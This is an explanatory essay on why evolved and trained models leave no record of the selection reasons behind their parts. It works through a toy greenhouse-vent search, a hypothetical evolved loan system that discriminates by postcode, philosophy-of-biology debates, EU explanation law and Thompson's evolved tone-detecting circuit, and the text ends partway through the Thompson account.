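# Why models trained by evolution-like search leave no inspectable record of the reasons behind their choices

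## What an evolutionary search does and what it writes down

Evolutionary search is a way to find a solution by computer when nobody knows how to write one directly. A program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones, varies those at random and repeats. The score, called fitness, determines which candidates the program keeps, copies or gives more weight. Engineers and researchers have used the method to produce electronic circuits, computer programs, game strategies and the connection weights of neural networks.

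The idea of evolutionary search is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) compared the education of a learning machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced a version in Germany for fluid dynamics problems, at first rolling dice to choose the random changes. John Holland developed another version, the genetic algorithm, at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s.

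An evolutionary search often produces a design that works well, but no one can explain why it has the parts it has. This is a familiar complaint about machine learning in general, but the history of an evolutionary search is unusually easy to keep. A run can write a search log with every candidate, its parents, the random changes that produced it and its score, but the log doesn't contain the reasons behind the finished design.

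### The loop

*Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the standard procedure for candidates coded as strings of bits. The program starts with a population of random strings and computes the fitness of each. It then picks two parents, with fitter strings more likely to be picked. With some probability, it cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps their tails, a step called crossover or recombination. For example, cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit gives 10011111 and 11100100. The program then mutates the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as one in a thousand. It repeats these steps until there are as many offspring as strings in the old population, and the offspring then replace the old population. This completes one generation, and a run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

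Selection is simple arithmetic. *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a classroom exercise from TJHSST, uses four five-bit strings that stand for numbers and scores each string by squaring its number. The string for 24 scores 576, about half of the population's total, and gets two places among the parents, while the string for 8 scores 64 and gets none.

Several related methods share this loop. A genetic algorithm works on strings of symbols or numbers, chooses parents by score and usually recombines them. Genetic programming does the same with computer programs, often by swapping branches between them. An evolution strategy, in the form now common for neural networks, tries many random perturbations of one central set of numbers and moves the center toward those that scored well. Population-based training trains many neural networks in the ordinary way, in parallel, and periodically replaces weak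 ones with altered copies of strong ones.

### A run small enough to check by hand

Suppose a programmer wants a controller for a greenhouse vent. Three sensors report whether the weather is hot, damp or windy, which makes eight combinations. A candidate is a string of eight bits, one for each combination, where 1 opens the vent and 0 closes it. Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod coded strategies for a repeated game in the same way. The string listed a move for each possible outcome of the earlier turns, and the player made the move listed for what had happened.

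The programmer has test data for six of the eight combinations. The data happen to include no weather that is both damp and windy.

| Position in string | Weather | Correct output in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cool, dry, calm | 0 |
| 2 | windy | 0 |
| 3 | damp | 1 |
| 4 | damp, windy | no test |
| 5 | hot | 1 |
| 6 | hot, windy | 0 |
| 7 | hot, damp | 1 |
| 8 | hot, damp, windy | no test |

Fitness is the number of correct outputs, from 0 to 6. The two best candidates in each generation become the parents of the next four, and a coin toss settles ties. To keep the example short, each child comes from either crossover or mutation. Here is the log of an invented run.

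| Candidate | Parents | Random change | String | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | none | random start | 0110 0100 | 2 |
| 1b | none | random start | 1010 1001 | 4 |
| 1c | none | random start | 0101 0010 | 3 |
| 1d | none | random start | 1100 0110 | 1 |
| 2a | 1c, 1b | position 1 from 1c, the rest from 1b | 0010 1001 | 5 |
| 2b | 1b | flip 6 | 1010 1101 | 3 |
| 2c | 1b | flip 8 | 1010 1000 | 4 |
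| 2d | 1c | flip 2 | 0001 0010 | 4 |
| 3a | 2a | flip 4 and 7 | 0011 1011 | 6 |
| 3b | 2a | flip 3 | 0000 1001 | 4 |
| 3c | 2a, 2c | positions 1–4 from 2a, the rest from 2c | 0010 1000 | 5 |
| 3d | 2c | flip 5 | 1010 0000 | 3 |

Candidates 2c and 2d tie for second place, and 2c wins the coin toss. Candidate 3a has a perfect score, so the programmer stops the run and installs 3a.

### Four questions about the vent

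The what-question covers what the system does, on which inputs, and what changed between two versions of it. For the vent, the log and the list of positions are enough to answer it. Candidate 3a opens the vent whenever the air is damp, and in dry air only when the weather is hot and calm. It differs from its parent 2a at positions 4 and 7.

The how-question is about the internal steps by which the finished system turns input into output. The log doesn't record these steps. The question is easy to answer for the vent because the programmer wrote the decoding routine, which reads the sensors, finds the matching position and outputs the bit. The answer would be the same for all twelve candidates.

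Suppose the vent opens on a hot, damp and windy afternoon. The decision reason is whatever features of that case made the difference to the output. The log records only totals over the tests, so it has no entry for that afternoon. But anyone with the string can change one feature at a time. Without the heat the vent still opens (position 4), and without the wind it still opens (position 7). Without the damp it closes (position 6). So the damp made the difference, but finding that out required an experiment on the finished controller.

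A part's selection reason is the effect that made candidates with that part score better and so survive. Candidate 3a opens the vent in damp wind because of the 1s at positions 4 and 8, but neither has a selection reason. The 1 at position 8 was in candidate 1b from its random start, and the 1 at position 4 arrived by the same mutation as the 1 at position 7. No test covered damp wind, so neither bit ever raised a score. A gardener might justify opening the vent on the grounds that damp air breeds mold and is worth letting out even at some risk to the glass, but this played no role in the search. The 1 at position 7 does have a selection reason, because it opened the vent in hot, damp weather and the tests rewarded that. The log records only that two bits changed and the score rose from 5 to 6.

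A fuller log would help somewhat. The method in *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) requires a family tree that also stores which test cases each candidate faced and how it did on them. With that record, a reader could see that the hot, damp case went from wrong to right between 2a and 3a. Each position of the vent string governs one kind of weather, so the credit would clearly belong to position 7. A weight in a neural network usually affects the output on many cases, so the same record would not show which weights deserved the credit.

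Evolved systems can still be readable. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, point out that evolutionary methods have long produced rule sets and decision trees that people can follow unaided. The vent controller is also easy to read, and the mold story is tempting because the controller's behavior fits in a sentence.

### Complete records with no reasons in them

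Better record-keeping would not fix this, because the run produces no reasons to record. Existing tools can already record ancestry in detail. *Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) presents a software library that can store every parent-child relation in a simulated population exactly. The simulation reports each birth and death, and the library assigns identifiers and, by default, deletes branches that have died out. Tracking 100,000 candidates over 40 generations took 296 mebibytes of memory at peak. ALife Data Standards' *Phylogeny Standard*, a common file format for such histories, requires an identifier and a list of ancestors for each entry and suggests times of origin and destruction. It also allows any further columns a researcher wants, which could include one for reasons.

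Tracking ancestry has practical limits. Phylotrack cannot yet handle offspring with two parents, except by tracking single genes. Without deletion, storage grows with the number of generations times the size of the population. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) deals with evolution experiments spread across a very large chip, where storing history leaves less memory for the simulation. Its method inserts markers into the candidates as they evolve and uses them afterwards to reconstruct the family tree. Overcoming these limits would only yield a more complete list of ancestors.

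Neural networks provide the most striking example of a complete record. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a genetic algorithm without crossover to evolve networks of more than four million weights that played Atari video games. Each child was its parent plus random noise:

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ)

Here θₙ is the full list of weights after n mutations, σ sets the size of the change, and ε(τₙ) is the noise that a random number generator produces from the seed τₙ. The same seed always gives the same noise, so the researchers could store a network as the seed for its starting weights and one seed for each mutation, a few thousand bytes in all. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) still uses this scheme, sending each child between computers as a parent's identifier and a seed.

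Anyone with the seeds, the settings and the code can rebuild every ancestor and every weight of the final network. But each seed is an arbitrary number that the program drew before the child had a score. The program then chose which lists of seeds to extend by comparing the scores of whole networks.

The record of an evolutionary search may be complete, but its only entries about merit are scores for whole candidates, which the search compares to select among them. The run never represents why a part was worth keeping, so the log could not have recorded a reason. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest explain that a genetic algorithm working on bit strings measures the fitness of the whole string, with no advance information about which pieces contribute to it.

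The scores also carry little information. Turing observed that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed their total number. In the vent run, the tests influenced the design of 3a only through twelve scores with seven possible values each, which is at most 34 bits, or little more than four typed characters.

An engineer building the same vent by hand might write in a design document, before choosing any parts, "keep closed in wind, because gusts break the panes". The engineer may be wrong about the panes, and the document may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, but it records a purpose that existed before the part and guided its choice. Turing saw the same advantage in a human experimenter, who is not restricted to random mutations and who, after tracing the cause of a weakness, can probably think of a change that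 would fix it. An ordinary evolutionary search does not trace the causes of weaknesses.

People have reasons for the fitness function. The programmer could write a comment in the test file explaining why the vent should close in a hot wind, but that comment wouldn't explain why any particular bit in 3a has the value it does.

### Hitchhiking, drift, knockout and reversion

Working backwards from a finished system requires four more terms. They are easiest to define on a lineage, the chain of ancestors from the starting candidate to the final one. Crossover makes this chain branch. For example, the lineage of 3a runs back through 2a to both 1b and 1c.

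Hitchhiking happens when a neutral or harmful change survives because the candidate containing it succeeded for other reasons. The flip at position 4 of 3a, for example, survived because of the useful flip at position 7. Hitchhiking can slow a search considerably. Mitchell and colleagues studied strings of 64 bits that scored eight points for each completed block of eight 1s. Once a string had completed a block, its descendants spread quickly, and the 0s elsewhere in the string spread with them and crowded out useful 1s. Partly for that reason, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the best string. A much simpler method, which flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell, needed 6,179.

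Drift is change that accumulates by chance because it makes little or no difference to the score. Candidate 2c differs from its parent 1b only at position 8, which no test covers, and it became a parent by winning a coin toss. This is drift rather than hitchhiking because no useful new change accompanied the one at position 8. The 64-bit problem has only nine possible scores, and *Heuristic algorithms in Evolutionary Computations and modular organization of biological macromolecules* (2019) describes how populations tend to wander among strings of equal fitness, with rare jumps to the next level. In *Interpreting the Tape of Life*, Dolson, Lalejini and colleagues suggest counting the beneficial, neutral and harmful mutations along a lineage. An unusually high share of neutral mutations can indicate that the lineage spent most of its time drifting.

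A knockout disables one part of a finished system to see what the system can no longer do. If the programmer forces position 5 of 3a to 0, the vent stays shut in hot, dry, calm weather and the score drops to 5.

A reversion undoes one past change in a later candidate to test whether the later ability depended on it. In 3a, undoing the flip at position 7 lowers the score from 6 to 5, while undoing the flip at position 4 leaves it at 6, so the flip at position 4 is the hitchhiker.

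## A rejected loan applicant: why "why" is harder than "what"

Much more depends on a system that decides who gets a mortgage than on a greenhouse vent. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) contains an early warning about evolved systems that make such decisions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote it as a chapter for a Cambridge handbook.

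"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" describes a hypothetical bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the system is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When someone submits applications from ten real people whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

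They write that if the system is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it judges applicants by race. They say programmers can much more easily inspect decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of which facts bear on which, with probabilities attached). An auditor inspecting one of these might discover that the system was using the addresses of applicants who were born or had lived in mostly poor areas.

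This is a cautious claim, hedged with "may" and "nearly", about an invented case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite no attempt to inspect an evolved system. Two paragraphs later they describe a bleaker possibility, in which every bank rejects an applicant and "nobody can find out even in principle" why. That goes too far, because their own story contains the start of an answer.

The system isn't given applicants' race, so it must make the same decision on two applications with identical entries. If it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones, their applications must differ in some entry that correlates with race. An auditor who can submit altered copies can swap entries between an accepted application and a rejected one until the decision changes, without understanding how the system works inside. This may be tedious, since a form with 40 entries allows 40 single swaps and 780 swaps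 of two entries at once.

Evolution is a way of producing a system, and a decision tree is one kind of system it can produce. So whether anyone can work out *how* the bank's system judges applicants depends mainly on what kind of system the bank evolved.

*Why* is harder to answer than *what*, partly because it can mean two different questions. The applicant wants the decision reason, while someone who asks why the system came to work that way wants the selection reason. A numerical example shows how different the answers can be.

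### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the bank evolves its system on the records of 1,000 past loans. A candidate system earns a point each time it rejects a borrower who defaulted or approves one who repaid. In these records, everyone from Riverside, a mostly black district, had missed two or more payments on earlier debts, and nobody from anywhere else had.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Repaid |
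|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, two or more missed payments | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Riverside, fewer missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, two or more missed payments | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, fewer missed payments | 800 | 60 | 740 |

Two candidates lead the final generation. One rejects everyone with a Riverside postcode, and the other rejects everyone who has missed two or more payments. They reject the same 200 people and approve the same 800, so both score 140 + 740 = 880. A coin toss breaks the tie, and the bank installs the winner, candidate 417. Both candidates are neural networks with thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which rule either one follows.

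The log lists candidate 417's parent, the random numbers the program added to its weights, and its score of 880. The losing candidate's entry has the same form and score. Results for each loan would not distinguish the two either, because both candidates produced the same decision on all 1,000.

In real records, the overlap is rarely perfect. Suppose ten of the Riverside borrowers had clean payment records and eight of those ten repaid. The missed-payments rule would be right about eight of them and the postcode rule about two, so their scores would differ by six points. Selection could then favor the missed-payments rule, but only if the search produced a candidate that followed it and selected strictly enough for six points in 1,000 to matter. A search can easily miss a difference that small.

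An auditor can learn what the past loans don't show by inventing two applicants whose applications are the same except that one lives in Riverside and has never missed a payment, while the other lives elsewhere and has missed three. Considering these applicants also reveals two more rules that fit the past loans equally well: reject anyone who meets either condition, and reject only those who meet both.

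| Rule | Score on past loans | Riverside, no missed payments | Elsewhere, three missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 880 | reject | approve |
| Missed payments | 880 | approve | reject |
| Either condition | 880 | reject | reject |
| Both conditions | 880 | approve | approve |

Candidate 417 rejects the applicant from Riverside and approves the other one. So it is using the postcode, at least for applicants like these.

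The person who sued lives in Riverside and has missed two payments. Under the postcode rule, the address is the decision reason, because a different address would have changed the outcome and a better payment record would not. The reason would be less clear under other rules. If the system rejected people for either the address or the missed payments, changing only one would not have saved the application. If it rejected only people with both, changing either would have been enough.

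The bank's lawyers might next ask why the system uses postcodes at all. Approving everyone would score 800. Rejecting people from Riverside adds 80 points, because it catches 140 defaulters and turns away 60 people who would have repaid. That gain is the selection reason for reading the postcode, but the system reads postcodes *rather than* payment records because of the coin toss.

The tie also weakens the bank's case if the bank defends the postcode rule in the lawsuit as a good predictor of default. The missed-payments rule was exactly as accurate on the past loans, so on that evidence the bank could have had the same accuracy without turning away people from Riverside who pay their debts.

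### What the scores leave open

The loan example fits a general argument:

1. The search keeps or discards candidates by comparing the scores of whole candidates.
2. Two properties that always occur together in testing earn the same score.
3. So the search would have made the same choices whichever of the two properties was responsible for the score.
4. Therefore the scores alone do not fix the selection reason.

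Properties can occur together in more than one way. Two rules may give the same verdict on every test, as the postcode and missed-payments rules do, or a part that doesn't help may survive selection because it is linked to one that does, as in the vent controller.

The argument is sound for an ordinary genetic algorithm, but it shows only that no one could have known from the scores alone which change had raised the score. For the vent, reversion showed which of the two changes was responsible.

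Philosophers of biology have debated the same gap in natural selection. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober explained it with his young son's toy. The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces the passage. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom.

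Suppose the smallest balls are all green and no other balls are. Green balls then end up at the bottom of the toy, so there is selection *of* green balls. But they got there because they were small, so there is selection *for* smallness and not for greenness.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it, while selection for a trait means that having it *causes* them to survive and reproduce better. The log of an evolutionary search can support the weaker claim by showing that candidates with a certain part scored higher on average, but explaining why the part was selected requires a claim about cause.

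Anyone can see that the toy's holes sort by size. Anyone can also inspect the bank's scoring procedure, which compares each verdict with what the borrower later did. But that procedure passes any candidate that rejects the right 200 people, on whatever grounds, so inspecting it does not reveal which grounds candidate 417 uses.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a much stronger conclusion. They argued that the theory of natural selection fails because it cannot account for selection for one trait and not for another that always accompanies it. For example, a heart's pumping and its thumping noise always occur together. Biologists hold that selection favored the pumping, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini asked what in the theory justifies that claim.

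*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) reconstructs the reasoning. If selection favored pumping and not thumping, then pumping would have spread and thumping would not have if the two had occurred separately. Something has to make that claim true. It could be the intentions of an agent, such as a breeder who wants woolly sheep and gets floppy ears as a side effect, or it could be scientific laws about which traits selection favors. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that there are no such laws, so they conclude that there is no selection for pumping as opposed to thumping.

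Fodor made an early version of the case in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books. Two weeks later, the magazine's *Letters* (2007) page carried a short reply. Two traits may occur together in nature while only one of them helps cause the reproductive advantage.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar point in their review of the book. They read it as claiming that there is no fact of the matter about which of two correlated traits causes success, and they objected that linked traits can have different effects.

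Sober adds that experiments can separate the traits. An experimenter could stop a heart from pumping but let it thump, or muffle the thump and let it pump, and see how the animal fares. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Sober also thinks biology has plenty of laws, which biologists call models. One, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, implies that selection will favor producing daughters in certain populations with too many males.

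Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that their critics had misread them. They called it "preposterous" to deny that one of two linked traits may be the real cause, or that scientists can find out which. They were objecting to natural selection itself, which responds only to the correlation between traits and fitness: "It can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". They also rejected Sober's definition. If "selected for" means "causes reproductive success", they argued, then biologists cannot use one to explain the other.

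The critics have the stronger argument on biology. One of two traits can cause success without selection having to distinguish them, just as the toy does not have to recognize size. But much of the dispute is about whether there can be a general theory of adaptation, which does not affect the bank's case. Both sides agree on the points that matter for evolved software. There is usually a fact about which property caused the success, and investigators can often discover it by experiment, but the selection process does not reveal it.

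Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that with artificial selection, it is easy to learn which trait was selected for, because one can ask the breeder. The programmers behind the bank's evolutionary search could not name such a trait, because they chose a score instead. They could only say that they wanted accurate predictions of default, which both rules gave.

The heart experiment is easy to repeat on the loan rules. If an auditor alters the 1,000 records so that every borrower appears to live outside Riverside, the postcode rule approves everyone and its score falls from 880 to 800, while the missed-payments rule still scores 880. Sober concedes that experiments on living animals give only indirect evidence about what happened in past populations. A programmer with a complete log can do better by rebuilding the ancestor in which the postcode rule first appeared, although a full test by reversion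 needs a record of the whole lineage.

### Causes, rationales and by-products

Biologists have names for the two kinds of "why". In a 1961 paper, "Cause and Effect in Biology", the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at a summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of August 25. The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass had arrived that day. Mayr called these *proximate* causes. The bird also ate insects and would have starved in a New Hampshire winter, and it had inherited an evolved disposition to respond to such cues. Mayr called these *ultimate* causes.

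Both answers are needed, because a complete account of the warbler's hormones would leave out winter starvation, and knowing about starvation would not predict the night of departure. In the bank's case, the proximate causes of a rejection are the postcode on the form and the calculations that turned it into a low score. The how-question and the decision reason are both about these proximate causes. The ultimate cause is that rejecting people from Riverside was worth 80 points during the search.

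The comparison is imperfect because Mayr's ultimate causes are facts about the conditions in which the ancestors of warblers lived and died, while the ancestors of candidate 417 were tested on only 1,000 records. If those records poorly represent the people who apply for loans today, the ultimate cause may have no bearing on whether the rule is any good now.

An ultimate cause can look like a plan. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that its foster parents will then bring it all the food. Neither the chick nor its biological parents know this, and natural selection has no thoughts. In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain why a behavior persists, although nobody ever had them in mind.

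Candidate 417 has a rationale of this sort, which is that people in Riverside defaulted more often, so rejecting them saved money. If a loan officer had thought this, it would have been the officer's reason, and the officer might have mentioned it in a memo that the plaintiff's lawyers could demand. But no one at the bank thought it, so the lawyers won't find it in any email or any line of the log, even though it correctly explains why the rule survived.

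Free-floating rationales are risky because anyone with some imagination can supply one for almost any feature. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against this in their 1979 paper "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". The domes of St. Mark's in Venice rest on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which the paper calls a spandrel. Putting a dome on arches always creates these spaces, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused fellow biologists of treating by-products like these as adaptations, and of accepting a story about a trait's usefulness merely because it was plausible.

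The bank could easily make this mistake. Suppose candidate 417 responds only to the first two digits of the postcode, which were enough to pick out Riverside in the past loans. The bank then opens a branch in Hillcrest, a new town whose postcodes start with the same two digits, and the system rejects everyone there. These rejections are a by-product of a shortcut that was good enough for Riverside. No one from Hillcrest appeared in the 1,000 records, so rejecting its residents never affected a score. An analyst might wrongly suggest that the system has detected the risk of unstable property prices in new towns.

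The property-price story might even be true of Hillcrest. A bank that checked would then find real evidence about prices and take it as confirmation. By-products are hard to catch because evidence that a feature would be useful now is easily mistaken for evidence that the search selected it for being useful.

### Who needs which answer

Researchers have recently made the same complaint about work on neural networks trained in the ordinary way, by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce error. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such networks and describe their computations. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most of this work explains what computations a model performs but leaves open the question "why did these computations develop?" They say that it neglects the "ultimate cause" of the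 structures it finds, a phrase close to Mayr's.

Their best example is selective neurons, units in an image classifier that respond to one class of image and not to others. Researchers hoped that these neurons would make networks easier to understand, since a neuron that responds only to cats seems to have an obvious function. Later work showed that selective neurons damaged performance, and other researchers then found that they were left over from an early stage of training. Anyone who had looked only at the finished network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what those neurons were for.

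So trained networks can contain misleading leftovers without any evolution. This supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky's decision to name neural networks alongside evolved algorithms, and it means a bank could not escape the problem by giving up evolutionary search. Gradient descent does, however, compute which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error on the current examples. These gradients are not reasons in any ordinary sense, but they assign credit to individual weights, which an ordinary genetic algorithm never does.

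The word "why" is also ambiguous in interpretability research. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and they hold that the reason for a model's prediction lies in its internal mechanisms. On that usage, fully answering the how-question also explains why the model made its prediction. Biderman and colleagues would say that the more interesting why-question is still open. The two papers disagree less than it appears, because they use "why" for different questions.

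Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish between explanations that reproduce a system's outputs and explanations that match the steps by which the system reaches them. Suppose an honest bank employee studies candidate 417's verdicts on the 1,000 loans and concludes that it rejects people with two or more missed payments. This explanation is false even though it fits every verdict. The employee could repeat it to rejected applicants for years without meeting a counterexample, as long as no one from Riverside with a clean record applied.

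Whether the false explanation matters depends on who is asking. A rejected applicant needs the true decision reason. An engineer who has to repair the system without breaking it needs to know how it works inside. Whoever runs the next search needs the selection reason, because without it they may remove the postcode from the forms and find that the new system uses the applicant's bank branch instead.

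Biderman and colleagues accept that companies can use explanations of why a model gave a certain output, for purposes such as product assurance and legal compliance, but they consider such explanations "fundamentally limited" as science. That seems right for scientists, but a rejected home loan applicant with a month to contest the decision seems to need such an explanation, and the history of the training run would be of little use to them.

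Even people who need the history have to be clear about which question they are asking. Biderman and colleagues discuss methods for finding the training examples most responsible for a behavior. Some estimate what would happen if one changed the data and trained again. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example contributed to this particular model. The answers can differ, and researchers often confuse the two questions.

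The bank could repeat its search 100 times with fresh random numbers. If about half the runs ended with a postcode rule, that would be good evidence that the 1,000 loans are a bad test set, because they leave a decision this important to chance. It would not explain why candidate 417 has the rule it has.

### What the applicant can demand

Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed ways to give applicants a useful explanation. The most influential proposal is in "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. In the paper's example, the bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

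The method looks for the smallest change that works. Let *x* be the real application, *f* the system's score for an application and *y′* the score needed for approval. The computer searches for an altered application *x′* that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the altered application gets the required score. The second, *d*, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. λ sets how much the score matters compared with the size of the change. The computer raises λ until the altered application comes close enough to approval.

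The applicant can understand a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you had lived outside Riverside, we would have approved the loan", without knowing how the system works inside. That statement is also exactly what the plaintiff in the bank's lawsuit needs. This kind of explanation works equally well for systems that people wrote by hand, trained or evolved, because it concerns the reason for the decision and not how the system arose.

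The bank still has some choice over which explanation to give. Someone has to decide whether moving house is a bigger change than one missed payment, and that decision affects which altered application counts as the closest. If the system rejected only people who had both a particular address and missed payments, the bank could truthfully cite either one, but if it had to give just one, it would probably not choose the address.

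European law has moved in a similar direction. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

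The word "actually" rules out the false story about missed payments, however well it fits the past decisions. Under the ruling, the bank also could not satisfy the law by publishing candidate 417's weights or the search log. If the bank claims trade secrecy, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people subject to decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. They can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organization that uses the system, here the bank, must provide the explanation, not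 the system's supplier. The same guide says that the article covers decisions in which a human took part, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that a machine made alone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, because it is in a different chapter and none of the exceptions in the amended *Article 113* mentions it.

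However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain, and it is uncertain how a court would respond. The GDPR right that the Austrian customer relied on does not depend on the AI Act's timetable.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. It is in the postponed part, so it will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027. The logs record events while the system is in use, so that people can trace malfunctions and monitor performance. They would help an auditor find the rejected applicants from Riverside and test altered copies of their applications, but they would not cover the search that produced candidate 417.

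The Act's technical documentation requirements come closer to covering that search. A supplier must describe the key design choices behind a high-risk system and their rationale. For candidate 417, the bank's programmers could explain why they used those 1,000 loans and counted correct verdicts, but they could give no rationale for the postcode because none of them chose it.

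## Thompson's tone-detecting circuit

Candidate 417 is imaginary. The most famous real circuit produced by evolutionary search distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, evolved it in the mid-1990s and then tried to find out how it worked, first alone and later with a colleague, Paul Layzell. Popular accounts usually end with Thompson baffled, but he and Layzell later answered several of the questions that had baffled him.

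### The experiment

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can rearrange by writing to the chip's memory. His had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbors using a simple logical rule such as AND, and it can also pass a neighbor's signal straight through. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports that he gave the search only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the rules and connections of those 100 cells.

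The finished circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a chip with a clock, a regular pulse that keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step, because the circuit can count clock pulses during each cycle of the tone. Thompson left out the clock and every other component made for measuring time. Many people thought the task was impossible. A cell on this chip reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a million nanoseconds. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article about the Sussex group, Taubes compares the task to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch.

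The search was an ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 50. The program copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a 70% chance of crossover and an average of 2.7 flipped bits per string. It loaded every candidate onto the real chip, without any simulation, and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the program computed

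fitness = (1/10) |k₁L − k₂H|

Here L is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone, H is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The vertical bars make the score the same whichever tone gets the higher voltage.

Thompson had to work to find a scoring rule that let the search make progress. His earlier experiments failed when he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. When he set k₁ and k₂ to the same value, the search got stuck on circuits that just copied the input to the output, because the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones. He then adjusted the constants so that copying scored zero.

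Testing one candidate took five seconds and the whole run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

### From a constant voltage to a clean signal

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed what the best candidate of each generation was doing.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts | constant 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
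| 650 | high, with occasional drops | still roughly a copy |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low | high |
| 4,100 | low | high |

Rare spikes still interrupted the output at generation 3,500, but they were gone by about generation 4,100. Nothing visibly changed after that, so Thompson took the best candidate of generation 5,000 as the finished circuit.

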